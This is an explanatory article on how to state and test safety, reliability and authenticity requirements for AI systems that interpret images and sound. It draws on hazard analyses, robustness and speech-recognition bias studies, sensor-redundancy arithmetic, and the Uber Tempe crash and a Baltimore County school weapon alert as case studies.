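# Safety, reliability and authenticity requirements for AI systems that interpret images and sound

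## Machines that interpret images and sound, and what can be required of them

A perception system uses a computer to turn images, video or sound into a report about the world. The report may be a label such as "pedestrian", a position, a transcript or a person's identity. A person or another system then acts on it. Some perception systems do a single job, such as reading number plates or taking dictation. Others are general models, like those behind chat assistants, that accept pictures and audio as well as text. Because a wrong report can lead to a wrong action, engineers and public bodies want to require that these systems be safe, reliable and authentic. In engineering, a requirement states what a system must do, under which conditions and how often, precisely enough that someone can check whether the system meets it.

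AI systems that interpret images and sound have varied uses. A pedestrian detector in a car locates people in images from a forward camera many times a second, and the car's planning software uses their positions to brake or steer. A transcription program in a clinic turns conversations between doctor and patient into text for the medical record. An identity check at a bank compares a caller's voice, or a face in front of a phone camera, with a stored sample and reports whether the voice or face is the account holder's.

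### From the scene to the decision

In all three, the signal passes through the scene, sensor, digital signal, learned model, report and decision, and problems can arise at any of these stages.

In the scene, light from the sun or a street lamp falls on a person and travels through air, rain or fog to the camera. In the clinic, speech crosses a room where a fan is running and two people may talk at once. In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied a standard hazard analysis to this part of the chain, covering light sources, objects, the medium, the observer and the algorithm. Nine computer-vision experts spent a year on it and listed more than 900 possible hazards, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger. Many are mundane. For example, one entry reproduced in *Our Annotated Version of CV HAZOP Checklist* is that an algorithm may mistake the shadow of a lamp outside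 the picture for an object. Deception can also begin in the scene, as when a fraudster holds a loudspeaker to the telephone.

The sensor then records part of what reaches it. *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* (2020) lists range, resolution, noise and calibration as the properties that determine how much information gets through. A camera with a focal length equivalent to 1,000 pixels shows a person 1.7 metres tall as 34 pixels high at 50 metres and 17 pixels high at 100 metres. A telephone line that carries 8,000 sound samples a second keeps nothing above 4,000 hertz, which removes much of the difference between "s" and "f". Later stages can estimate the missing detail but cannot recover it.

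The sensor outputs a digital signal, which is a long list of numbers. Software may compress the signal, a network may drop pieces of it, and a person may edit it or replace it with another file. For example, an attacker may bypass the camera by feeding the identity check a prepared video instead of the live stream.

The learned model is a mathematical function with very many adjustable parameters that turns the signal into scores. Czarnecki and Salay, in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019), trace several sources of uncertainty to how developers make such a function. The training examples may leave out some situations or contain too few of them. The people who label the examples make mistakes. Even with good data, it remains uncertain what the model has learned. The conditions of use, including the sensor, may also differ from those in training,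 which engineers call distribution shift.

Next the system turns scores into a report. A detector's score of 0.62 for a patch of the picture puts a pedestrian in the report only if it meets the threshold a developer chose. Lowering the threshold makes the car miss fewer people but brake for more shadows. The transcriber selects one string of words from many candidates, and the result can be a sentence that nobody spoke.

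The last step is deciding what to do with the report. The car's planning software usually has to treat the report as true because it has no other information about the road. If a doctor reads the transcript, she can compare it with her memory of what was said.

Computer engineers already had terms for how problems spread along such a chain. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call the cause of a problem a fault, the incorrect part of the system's internal state that results an error, and the departure from correct service that a user receives a failure. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it. A detector trained on pictures without wheelchairs has such a fault, which is harmless until a wheelchair crosses the road. One component's failure then becomes an external fault for the next. If the detector misses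 the wheelchair, the planning software receives a bad input and may hit someone even if it does everything correctly from there on.

### Where the subject came from

Some of the earlier work on machines that see and hear was called "cognitive computing", a term that has had several meanings. At IBM it first meant imitating the brain. Modha (2011), in *Communications of the ACM*, described the aim as uniting neuroscience, supercomputing and nanotechnology to find and deliver the brain's core algorithms. Gianchandani (2011) reported in *Mind-Powered Chip* that Modha's group designed an experimental chip along those lines the same year, as part of an initiative funded by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency.

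IBM later used the term far more broadly. John Kelly, an IBM senior vice president, applied it in *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing* to systems that learn "rather than being explicitly programmed", and named Watson, the program that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as the first widely seen example. He called cognitive systems probabilistic, in contrast to older, deterministic ones. IBM's current account, *What is cognitive computing?* by Schneider and Smalley, includes visual and auditory input and names speech recognition and object detection among the component technologies. The term now covers so much of machine learning that calling a system cognitive gives little information about it.

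In an early attempt to attach requirements to "cognitive systems", Peercy, Shaneyfelt and colleagues (2006) asked whether the methods that Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, used to keep weapons and reactors safe, reliable and secure would also work for technology built on models of human thought, some of it for use inside the body. They ranked reliability among the highest-priority risks, alongside privacy and legal ownership, based on workshops, a questionnaire and focus groups. Their paper, *Investigating Surety Methodologies for Cognitive Systems*, records the concerns people had in 2006 more than it sets requirements for systems that interpret images and sound.

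China ran the largest programme under this name. In 2008 the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) launched a research plan called "Cognitive Computing of Visual and Auditory Information". It ran until 2017 and cost about $27 million, according to Wang (2017), in *AI and Intelligent Vehicles Future Challenge (IVFC) in China*. Researchers were to prove their models on a common platform, driverless vehicles, for which NSFC held a yearly competition from 2009.

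The plan's 2008 and 2014 guides for applicants contain no general requirement that perception be safe, reliable and authentic. NSFC set targets for the whole vehicle in the 2008 guide, *重大研究计划“视听觉信息的认知计算”2008年度项目指南*. The vehicle had to cover about 2,000 kilometres of motorway with a human in control for less than 3% of the distance, and about 200 kilometres of country road with less than 4%. It also had to merge and overtake safely and avoid hitting pedestrians, cyclists, trees and poles. One topic suggested for smaller grants was "high reliability" planning of local paths in difficult surroundings.

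NSFC's research plan had funded 84 projects by the time of its 2014 guide, *“视听觉信息的认知计算”重大研究计划2014年度项目指南*. In the guide, NSFC required a rehabilitation device that disabled people steer with brain signals to be "safe and reliable" and to withstand extreme light, noise and electromagnetic radiation. It also offered money to develop test standards for driverless vehicles, which suggests that it did not regard the existing ones as sufficient.

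The motorway target is a proper requirement, since anyone with a map and a logbook can check it, but it applies to the car's driving rather than its perception. Three per cent of 2,000 kilometres is 60 kilometres whether the human took over out of caution or a second before a collision. The figure also doesn't measure how often the car's perception was wrong without consequences.

### Learning from examples, without a specification

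Requirements on perception itself are harder to write, because nobody can specify exactly what a pedestrian looks like. "An upright human figure on or near the road" excludes wheelchair users and children who have fallen over, but includes a figure on a poster. Any correction would add more words like "figure" and "near" that someone would have to define in terms of pixels.

So developers instead collect pictures as examples, and people mark the pedestrians in them. A training program feeds each picture to the model, measures how much the output differs from the marks, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. After very many repetitions, the model's output mostly agrees with the marks, and it may agree on new pictures too. Speech recognition models are trained in much the same way, using recordings and transcripts.

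This is a good way to build a detector, but it complicates verification, which means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Avižienis and colleagues note that testers looking for development mistakes generally judge results against the specification. For a program that sorts a list, the specification fits in one line and a second program can check every answer. The only reference for the detector is the set of marked pictures, which gives the right answers for those pictures and no others.

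Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, examined how this affects established practice in the car industry. The functional-safety standard for cars, ISO 26262, at that time relied on engineers reading the source code and on tests that exercise every part of it. They found that neither method suits a neural network, and automotive experts in their Swedish workshops agreed. A network's code is short, repetitive arithmetic, and processing a single image may execute nearly all of it. The network detects pedestrians because of the values of its parameters, possibly hundreds of millions of them, and an inspector learns very little by reading those values.

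Requirements can still be numerical. The 863 Program (2010), a Chinese state programme for high technology separate from the NSFC plan, required an in-car system to recognise pedestrians within 50 metres with at least 90% accuracy. But this target leaves open who counts as a pedestrian, whether a tester should count people or single video frames, and what the light and weather should be. Two laboratories could test the same detector on different pictures, get 95% and 70%, and both be right, so whoever chooses the test pictures in effect decides what the requirement means.

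Engineers can derive requirements from the harm a wrong report would do, or from what people can recognise under the same conditions. They can also state a narrower property in a formal language, so that it can be proved. These are only partial solutions, because none of them supplies the missing definition of a pedestrian.

### Reliability, safety and authenticity

The terms have settled meanings elsewhere in computing. The 2004 taxonomy and *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, define most of them. BSI, the British standards body, lists the vocabulary as current but under review. The right-hand column adapts the terms to perception systems.

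| Term | Avižienis and colleagues | ISO/IEC | For a perception system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | Ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions | Probability of correct reports over a stated period of use in the operational domain |
| Safety | Absence of catastrophic consequences for users and environment | Not leading, under defined conditions, to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment | Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, judged for the whole system in its setting |
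| Integrity | Absence of improper alterations to the system | For data, no unauthorised alteration; for systems, accuracy and completeness | No improper alteration of the signal or the system |
| Authenticity | Integrity of a message's content and origin, possibly also of its time | Being what it claims to be | The signal or its source is what someone claims it to be |
| Robustness | Dependability in the face of external faults | Keeping up performance under a variety of circumstances | Degree to which correct behaviour survives changes in the input |

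The operational domain is the range of places, light, weather, noise, speakers and devices in which a system has to work. A reliability figure means nothing without it, since a transcriber that does well in a quiet office may do badly in an emergency ward. The figure also needs a time period, because a detector that classifies 99.99% of video frames correctly will still get about eleven frames wrong every hour at 30 frames a second.

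No single text appears to set safety, reliability and authenticity requirements together for perception systems. ISO/IEC define terms but set no thresholds. Avižienis and colleagues come closer. They write that a specification must state how frequent and how severe failures may be, for which kinds of fault and in which environment, but they leave the figures to whoever writes the specification.

"Authentic" is also ambiguous. In both texts it concerns the claimed origin of a message or entity, which for a perception system means the origin of the signal. People also loosely call a transcript authentic when they mean that it is true to the recording. That property needs its own name, faithfulness. A report is faithful if it contains only what the received signal supports. If the clinic's transcriber adds a drug that neither doctor nor patient mentioned, the transcript is unfaithful even though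 the recording is authentic.

A system can also be reliable without being safe. Suppose that a detector reports every pedestrian within 50 metres, in all weathers. It more than meets the target of the 863 Program, and by that standard it is as reliable as a detector can be. A car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour covers those 50 metres in 1.5 seconds, but hard braking on a dry road (about 7 metres per second squared) needs roughly 80 metres, before any delay in applying the brakes. If a person comes into the detector's range straight ahead, the detector reports them correctly, but the car cannot stop in time. At 30 kilometres an hour, the same brakes need only about 5 metres, so the car has ample room to stop. The detector is the same in both cases, so testing it alone cannot establish that the car is safe.

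A bank's voice identity check can fail even when the system correctly reports a match. A fraudster can record the account holder during one call and play the recording to the bank in another. The system matches the recording to the stored sample because the voice is hers, but the bank wrongly concludes that she is on the line. A better voice comparison would not prevent this mistake, since it would only confirm the match with more confidence.

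## Reliability under the conditions of use

Developers usually publish an accuracy figure for a perception system, measured on a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of test pictures or recordings with known answers. That figure alone does not establish the system's reliability. A reliability figure must also specify a period of use and an operational domain, and Borg and colleagues add a level of confidence. A benchmark score specifies no period of use, and it covers only the conditions that the people who collected the data happened to record.

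Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 1% of people in clear weather and 20% in fog. If 2% of the people in the benchmark appear in fog, the detector misses 1.4% overall. In a valley where 30% of winter encounters happen in fog, the same detector misses 6.7%. The error rate in use is the average of the error rates in each condition, weighted by how often each condition occurs, so a benchmark gives the overall error rate for only one mix of conditions.

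The period matters even more because errors come in runs. If the detector that gets about eleven video frames wrong every hour failed on each frame independently, the chance of an hour without any error would be about 0.002%. But neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so a detector that fails on one will often fail on the next. If the errors come in runs of eleven, there is about one run an hour, and the chance of an error-free hour rises to about 37% with the same accuracy. This isn't necessarily better for the car, though, since a run of eleven frames hides a pedestrian for over a third of a second, while planning software can often bridge a single missing frame.

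Speech recognisers can make far more errors in use than on a benchmark. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct text. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine openly available recognisers. On LibriSpeech, a benchmark of audiobook recordings, Wav2Vec2-large had an error rate of 1.8% and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B one of 1.6%, so a buyer might have thought them equally accurate. On Fair-Speech, a collection of sentences that American speakers read into mobile devices, Wav2Vec2-large had an error rate of 32.2% and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B one of 4.7%.

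### What changes between the test and the street

Distribution shift, the gap between training or test data and the conditions of use, causes such drops. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes a common form, covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for any given input does not. For example, the correct label for a car seen through a frosted windscreen is still "car".

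Fog, for example, scatters light from a pedestrian away from the camera and scatters daylight into it. If a fifth of the pedestrian's light gets through, a coat 50 grey levels darker than the wall behind it (on the usual scale of 0 to 255) is only 10 levels darker in the picture. The outline the model learned to respond to becomes faint, and the model's score may fall below the reporting threshold. A new camera can cause a similar problem on a clear day. If it sharpens edges more or renders colours differently from the old one, the pixel values change in every picture although the street looks the same.

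Reverberation is a comparable case in sound. In a large bare room, speech reaches the microphone directly and then again as reflections from the walls. Engineers measure this by the time a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels. At one second, each syllable is still audible as the next ones arrive. When Ginjala and colleagues added this much reverberation to the Fair-Speech recordings, the error rate rose to 35.0% for Wav2Vec2-large but only to 5.0% for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B.

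Real rooms combine several disturbances. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven live transcription systems on audiobook sentences played through a loudspeaker in a room, with a distant microphone and several people talking in the background. Error rates ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%, and most of the errors were missing words. Systems that cope with one disturbance at a time may therefore still be unusable when the speaker is across a busy room.

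### A requirement based on what people can see

No developer can collect pictures of every kind of fog and frost, so a requirement has to state how much change a system must withstand. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases this limit on human sight, so that a change to a picture that doesn't affect people's decisions should not affect the system's either.

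They first needed a measure of how much a picture has changed. The settings of the image-editing software won't do, because brightening a dark picture makes a car easier to see and brightening a bright one makes it harder. They used two existing measures of image quality instead. One, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, detects changes that people cannot see. The other, Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), scores how well the altered picture preserves the visual information in the original. It equals 1 when quality is perfect, falls towards 0 as quality drops, and exceeds 1 when the alteration improves the picture. The visual change, Δv, is then:

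Δv = 0, if the change is invisible or improves the picture

Δv = 1 − VIF, otherwise

On this scale Hu and colleagues defined two classes of requirement. The first, correctness-preservation, concerns a performance measure *m*, such as the percentage of pictures that the system labels correctly:

*m*(altered pictures with Δv ≤ *c*) ≥ *m*(original pictures)

The second, prediction-preservation, concerns *s*, the share of pictures whose label stays the same after the alteration:

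*s*(pairs with Δv ≤ *p*) ≥ *s*(pairs with Δv ≤ *ε*)

Here *c* and *p* are the largest changes that people tolerate, and *ε* is a very small change. The second comparison uses barely altered pictures because comparing originals with themselves would always give 100%, a score that perhaps no system could match. Engineers can also make this comparison with unlabelled pictures.

The alterations were chosen by matching 50 image transformations from two software collections against the CV-HAZOP hazard checklist. Transformations that matched no relevant hazard or could not vary continuously were excluded, and one was kept for each checklist entry. This left eight: colour-channel changes, contrast changes, brightness changes, colour jitter, defocus blur, frost, JPEG compression and random noise.

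About 2,000 people then took part in an online experiment. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose between "car" and "not car". Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same picture. For each transformation, the researchers sorted 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures by Δv and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse. For frost, people's accuracy held up to a Δv of 0.84 and their answers stayed consistent up to 0.91. A system that recognises cars must therefore be as accurate on frosted pictures up to 0.84 as on clear ones, and its labels must stay as consistent up to 0.91 as they are under barely visible frost.

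These thresholds depend on the pictures. When the experiment was repeated with CIFAR-10, a collection of very small, blurry images, both frost thresholds fell to 0.61. A manufacturer that changes its camera may therefore need new human data before it can state the requirement. The thresholds seem stable within a single collection, since random subsets with 60% of the pictures gave matching curves.

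Hu and colleagues checked 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. The shortfalls varied widely. Within the human range for frost, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, fell from 99.6% to 99.1%, while that of RLAT, one of the classifiers for the small CIFAR-10 images, fell from 99.5% to 94.1%. Three classifiers kept their labels under frost slightly better than required, but not by enough to rule out chance.

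The pass mark was also very strict. To pass, a classifier's estimated loss of accuracy plus 1.645 standard deviations had to be zero or less. For ResNet50 under random noise, the estimated loss was 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. With that standard deviation, a classifier would have needed to score about one percentage point higher on noisy pictures than on clean ones, so even one that lost no accuracy would have failed. The measured losses are therefore more informative than the fact that every classifier failed.

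The method reveals gaps in older tests. ImageNet-C is the standard test of natural corruptions, which are changes such as noise, blur, weather and compression that are not intended to deceive the model. It applies each corruption at five fixed strengths. Hu and colleagues found that for frost, defocus blur and random noise, even the highest strength is below what people can tolerate.

However, neither inequality gives the probability that a report is correct. Both compare a system with itself, so a poor system can pass. In one worked example, ResNet50 labels a third of the pictures correctly both before and after a change in brightness, which satisfies correctness-preservation. The researchers also sampled each transformation's settings evenly across their range, although heavy frost is rare in most places and absent in some. To turn such a test into a measure of reliability, an engineer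 would have to add a minimum accuracy and weight each condition by how often the system will encounter it.

### Is human performance the right bar?

For a task that people do today, such as spotting cars, it seems reasonable to expect a machine to see at least what people see, but people also fail in some conditions. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which people sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories. In 11 of the 65 distortion conditions, people did no better than chance, so a machine could meet a requirement based on human sight there by guessing. That may be fair if the picture has lost all its information, but human failure does not prove that it has. When Li and colleagues covered pictures with small stickers from other images, a large vision model classified 24.6% of them correctly. After further training on that distortion,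 it reached 67.4%, so the pictures still contained usable information.

In other conditions people cope, but machines can do better. Li and colleagues compared 19 people with 58 vision models on six artificial distortions. The best model and the best person were about equal on three of them. On the other three (stickers, overlaid geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares), the best model did far better. If models only had to match human performance, a developer could use a much worse model than the best available. Such a requirement can also permit inconsistent answers. In the car experiment, people's answers became less consistent once a change in contrast exceeded a Δv of only 0.28, and a pedestrian has no reason to accept the same inconsistency from a car. The people in that experiment also had only a fifth of a second to look, much less than an attentive driver usually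 has.

A model can match people's accuracy and still make different mistakes. Error consistency measures whether two observers fail on the same pictures, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Li and colleagues found values between 0 and 0.4 for people and models. In the data that Xu and colleagues analysed, people agreed with each other more than almost any model agreed with them, although the models were image classifiers and early vision-language models rather than the large ones now in use. Some individual errors are also strange. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) includes a scene in which a Gemini model reported a lamp as a second gun.

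If a driver and a detector each miss 1% of pedestrians, but different ones, the driver can catch many of the detector's misses, provided she keeps watching. But she will find those misses hard to predict, because the detector may miss pedestrians in plain view. Human performance is a sensible minimum in conditions that people handle well, but the requirements also need a limit on how often the system may be wrong and a list of errors it must not make.

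### Large multimodal models

Models trained on enormous collections of web pictures have closed much of the gap on ordinary corruptions, partly because the web is full of blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. Li and colleagues found examples of ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION, a huge web collection used for training. They also compared the datasets statistically and found ImageNet-C much closer to LAION than their own distortions were. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect training on the same kinds of damage. That doesn't matter to someone whose cameras produce those kinds of damage, but the score gives less assurance about conditions that nobody foresaw.

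The two general multimodal models in the study, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, had serious difficulty with the new distortions, but the best specialised vision models matched or beat people on the same pictures. The makers of both general models have since replaced them.

*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found that vision-language models, which take pictures and text together, were fairly robust to many common corruptions but more sensitive to noise, blur and snow. It also found that robustness can be illusory, because corruption seemed to do little harm to some models' final answers, but those answers made poor use of the visual information even when the picture was clean. A model that barely uses the picture loses little accuracy when the picture gets worse, so robustness tests also have to measure accuracy on clean pictures.

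*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* followed a decade of models that describe scenes and found that recognition errors declined over time. The remaining errors seem to come more from unfamiliar things than from damaged pictures. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) tested 37 vision-language models and variants on concepts from outside any fixed list of categories, and found widespread failures to recognise them. A car's vision system, for example, might fail to recognise an unusual vehicle or a costume even in a clear image.

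### Who the recogniser understands

For speech recognition, the conditions of use include who is speaking. Ginjala and colleagues used about 43,000 English recordings to compare the error rates of nine recognisers between groups of speakers. In the Fair-Speech dataset, all speakers read sentences from the same set of prompts, so differences in vocabulary cannot explain differences in error rates. The recordings used to compare accents came from Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud. The table gives word error rates in per cent for four of the recognisers.

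| Recogniser | LibriSpeech, all speakers | Fair-Speech, White | Fair-Speech, Black | Common Voice, Canadian accent | Common Voice, Indian accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 1.8 | 26.3 | 41.6 | 11.8 | 25.2 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 1.9 | 9.4 | 10.2 | 3.6 | 19.0 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 2.4 | 7.6 | 12.1 | 4.3 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 1.6 | 2.8 | 8.5 | 4.6 | 7.8 |

Black speakers had the highest error rate with all nine recognisers, though for Whisper-large-v3 the difference from White speakers was within the margin of error. Larger models were not always more accurate. On Indian-accented speech, Whisper-large-v3 did worse than the much smaller Whisper-small, which had an error rate of 17.6%. About half of the large model's errors were words it had added.

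The ratio between groups' error rates can mislead. Wav2Vec2-large had the smallest ratio between its best and worst ethnic groups, but only because its error rates were high for every group. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest error rate for Black speakers, yet it had a threefold gap between groups because it made so few errors for White speakers. When Ginjala and colleagues silenced 30% of each recording, the ratio between ethnic groups shrank for every recogniser as errors rose for all groups. This would count as an improvement under a requirement that limits only the ratio, so the requirement also needs a ceiling on each group's error rate.

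The measured gap in error rates between men and women also depends on the choice of recordings. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had an error rate of 8.0% for both men and women on Common Voice, but 6.8% for men and 3.1% for women on Fair-Speech. A developer who tested only on Common Voice would have found no gap.

Gaps also appear in systems that transcribe speech sounds instead of words. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) found higher error rates for Latino and Asian speakers than for nearly every American regional group in one of its datasets. Treating similar sounds as equal narrowed the gap but did not remove it. Adding video can create a further gap. *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) found that the error rates of recognisers that use both sound and video varied with the ethnicity and gender of the face on screen.

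A person's manner of speaking can affect transcription accuracy as much as accent does. Mansoor and colleagues found that Zoom's transcription service and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had nearly the same error rate on quiet English dictation, 7.4% and 7.3%, but 34.7% and 8.8% on whispered dictation. That test had one reader and only 16 whispered messages, but the difference also appeared in recordings of 107 people reading a well-known passage. Whispering raised Zoom's error rate from 0.9% to 25.0% and GPT-Live-Transcribe's from 1.3% to 2.1%. Most of Zoom's errors were missing words, which a reader may not notice. Yet Zoom had the lowest error rate of all the systems when people were talking in the background, so the best system depends on where it will be used.

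Some of these losses came from software around the model. Many dictation programs use a small detector to discard audio that seems to contain no speech. Whisper's error rate on whispered messages rose from 10.1% to 51.4% when Mansoor and colleagues put such a detector in front of it. A hospital that tests only the model could miss this increase.

Neither Ginjala and colleagues nor Mansoor and colleagues report error rates for people with speech impairments. *Beyond WER* (2026) cites the nearest figure, from earlier work in which Whisper transcribed only 56% of disfluent words correctly. Nearly everyone hesitates or says "um", so this figure does not measure stammering or the slurred speech that can follow a stroke, but it does suggest that speakers who often repeat or break off words will have higher error rates than the averages. A clinic that treats such patients would have to include them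 in the operational domain and test with recordings of them.

Noise can also affect some groups of speakers more than others. When Ginjala and colleagues added noise 10 decibels quieter than the speech, the error rate of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian-accented speakers but fell from 4.6% to 3.9% for Canadian speakers. If a buyer set a ceiling of 10%, the recogniser would meet it on average over Common Voice, where its error rate is 7.8%, and for Indian-accented speakers in a quiet room, but not for the same speakers with the added noise. The buyer would discover this only if the requirement set the ceiling for each group in each condition.

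## Safety and the harm a wrong report can cause

An error ceiling for each group of speakers limits how often a recogniser goes wrong, but it doesn't account for how much harm an error can cause. A word error rate counts a dropped "not" the same wherever it occurs. If it is missing from the captions for a lecture, a student may be puzzled for a moment. If the clinic's transcriber drops it from "she should not take penicillin", the patient may receive a drug that could kill her.

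A safety assessment has to cover the whole system in its setting, including the people who act on a report and the time they have to notice that it is wrong. Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and no test of a detector can determine that.

### From a harm to a requirement

A hazard analysis starts with the harm and works back to the component. Under ISO 26262, engineers list the hazards of each function in a car and rate them by how often people are exposed to the situation, how well the driver can control it and how severe the injury could be. According to Borg and colleagues, these ratings combine into an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development and testing. Functions below level A need only ordinary quality management. The level sets how rigorous the work must be, but engineers have to analyze a particular situation to work out the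 required detection distance.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour on a wet city street when a person walks into its path. If the brakes slow the car by 4 metres per second squared, it needs 24 metres to stop. If the detector takes half a second to report the person and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car travels another 11 metres before it starts to slow. The detector must therefore report a person 35 metres ahead within half a second. The car can't stop in time if someone steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, so it has to drive more slowly past parked vans.

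The potential harm also determines which objects a detector must report. Hitting a wheelchair user is as bad as hitting a pedestrian, so a car's detector must report both, but it does not need to tell them apart for the car to brake.

To find how often the detector may miss someone, suppose that a person steps out like this once in 1,000 hours of driving. When the car fails to brake, an attentive driver prevents nine collisions in ten. The manufacturer is willing to accept one such collision in 10 million hours. The probability *p* of a miss must then satisfy:

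1/1,000 × *p* × 1/10 ≤ 1/10,000,000

So *p* can be at most 1 in 1,000. The figures are invented, but they correspond to the three ratings in ISO 26262. The first figure is exposure, the 1/10 is controllability, and the limit on the right is low because of severity. If there is no driver, or the driver is looking at a phone, the limit on *p* drops to 1 in 10,000, although the detector is the same. Showing that a detector meets either limit can take a great deal of test driving.

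The requirement also needs to define a "miss". At 30 frames a second, the car travels less than half a metre during one missed frame, but 28 metres during a two-second miss. If the person is visible from 60 metres away, the car has 25 metres, or 1.8 seconds, before it reaches the 35-metre point, so a two-second miss can make the report too late. The requirement should therefore count encounters in which the report came too late, rather than wrong frames.

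False reports need their own limit, in addition to the limit on missed detections, because a car that brakes hard for a shadow on a motorway may be hit from behind. A single detector may have no threshold that meets both limits.

### Sensors that fail together

One remedy is to add a second sensor, such as radar, which uses radio waves, or lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The car then brakes if either sensor detects a person. If each sensor misses 1 person in 1,000 and the misses are independent, the two together miss 1 person in 1,000,000.

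If 5% of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects both at once, these shared misses occur at a rate of 0.05 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 20,000. Coincidences among the other misses add less than 1 in 1,000,000. The pair therefore misses about 50 times as often as it would if the sensors' misses were independent. A third sensor with the same weakness would hardly help, since the shared cause would make it miss too.

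Two sensors can also miss the same person more often than their average miss rates suggest, even when they share no faulty part and neither miss causes the other. Suppose both work perfectly in clear air, each misses 1 person in 10 in fog, and 1% of encounters happen in fog. Each sensor then misses 1 person in 1,000 overall. If their misses in fog are independent, both miss 1 person in 100 in fog, which is 1 in 10,000 over all encounters. Multiplying their average miss rates would give only 1 in 1,000,000. Joint misses therefore have to be measured in each condition of the operational domain.

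Cameras and lidar depend on light, which fog scatters. Radar waves pass through fog much more easily, but a person reflects them more weakly than a car does. Low sun can blind a camera without affecting radar. Fraunhofer IKS's *Dependable Environment Perception* describes all three types of sensor as having weaknesses that depend on the situation. Kshirsagar's *Trustworthy AI for Safety-Critical Perception and Decision Systems* recommends combining them so that performance declines gradually when one fails. Neither gives a figure for how often the sensors fail together in traffic, so the 5% above is only an assumption.

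A shared cause of failure can also lie outside the sensors. If one program combines all the signals and predicts where people will walk, an error in that program makes all the sensors ineffective at once. This is roughly what happened in Tempe, Arizona.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street-lit road away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo with one operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and video.

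| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down, towards where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| After that | It also classifies her as an unknown object and as a bicyclist |
| 1.2 seconds | It determines that a collision is imminent and that its permitted braking cannot prevent it |
| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
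| 0.02 seconds | The operator begins to steer left |
| Impact | The car is travelling at 63 kilometres an hour |

Fortune (2019) reported that the car's radar was the first sensor to detect her. She was then about 100 metres away. The car was travelling at 72 kilometres an hour, and a car at that speed can stop in about 29 metres on a dry road. The sensors had detected her early enough for the car to stop, and the system tracked her until the crash.

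NTSB investigators, quoted by Streetsblog USA (2019), wrote that the system could not correctly predict the pedestrian's path because it kept changing her classification. Software predicts that a vehicle will follow its lane and a pedestrian will cross it, so a new label can change the predicted path. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, an omission that better training images would not have corrected.

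Other failures made the error fatal. Uber's engineers had added a one-second delay before planned braking to avoid reacting to false alarms, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The car was also designed not to brake in an emergency if braking could only soften a collision, not prevent it. Hard braking from 1.2 seconds before impact, even with a half-second delay, would have cut the impact speed to roughly 43 kilometres an hour and the car's energy by more than half. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them.

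The operator was streaming a television show. NTSB concluded that if she had been attentive, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also found that Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely reviewed the video of the remaining operators. NTSB called Herzberg's crossing unsafe and said drugs may have affected it. A hazard analysis still has to include unsafe crossings, because people do make them.

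### The school alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, a program that searches security-camera pictures for weapons flagged a possible gun at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The object was a crumpled Doritos bag belonging to Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student. Stevens reports in the *AFRO* that the alert was called off, but the principal still told a police officer assigned to the school about it, and that officer called the county police. Officers arrived and handcuffed Allen at gunpoint.

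Particle News, a news aggregator, gives a timeline that it attributes to school district records. The program, made by Omnilert, raised the alert at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff cancelled it by 7:06. The principal passed it on at 7:17, and police arrived at about 7:23. If these times are right, safety staff had cancelled the alert 11 minutes before the principal acted on it.

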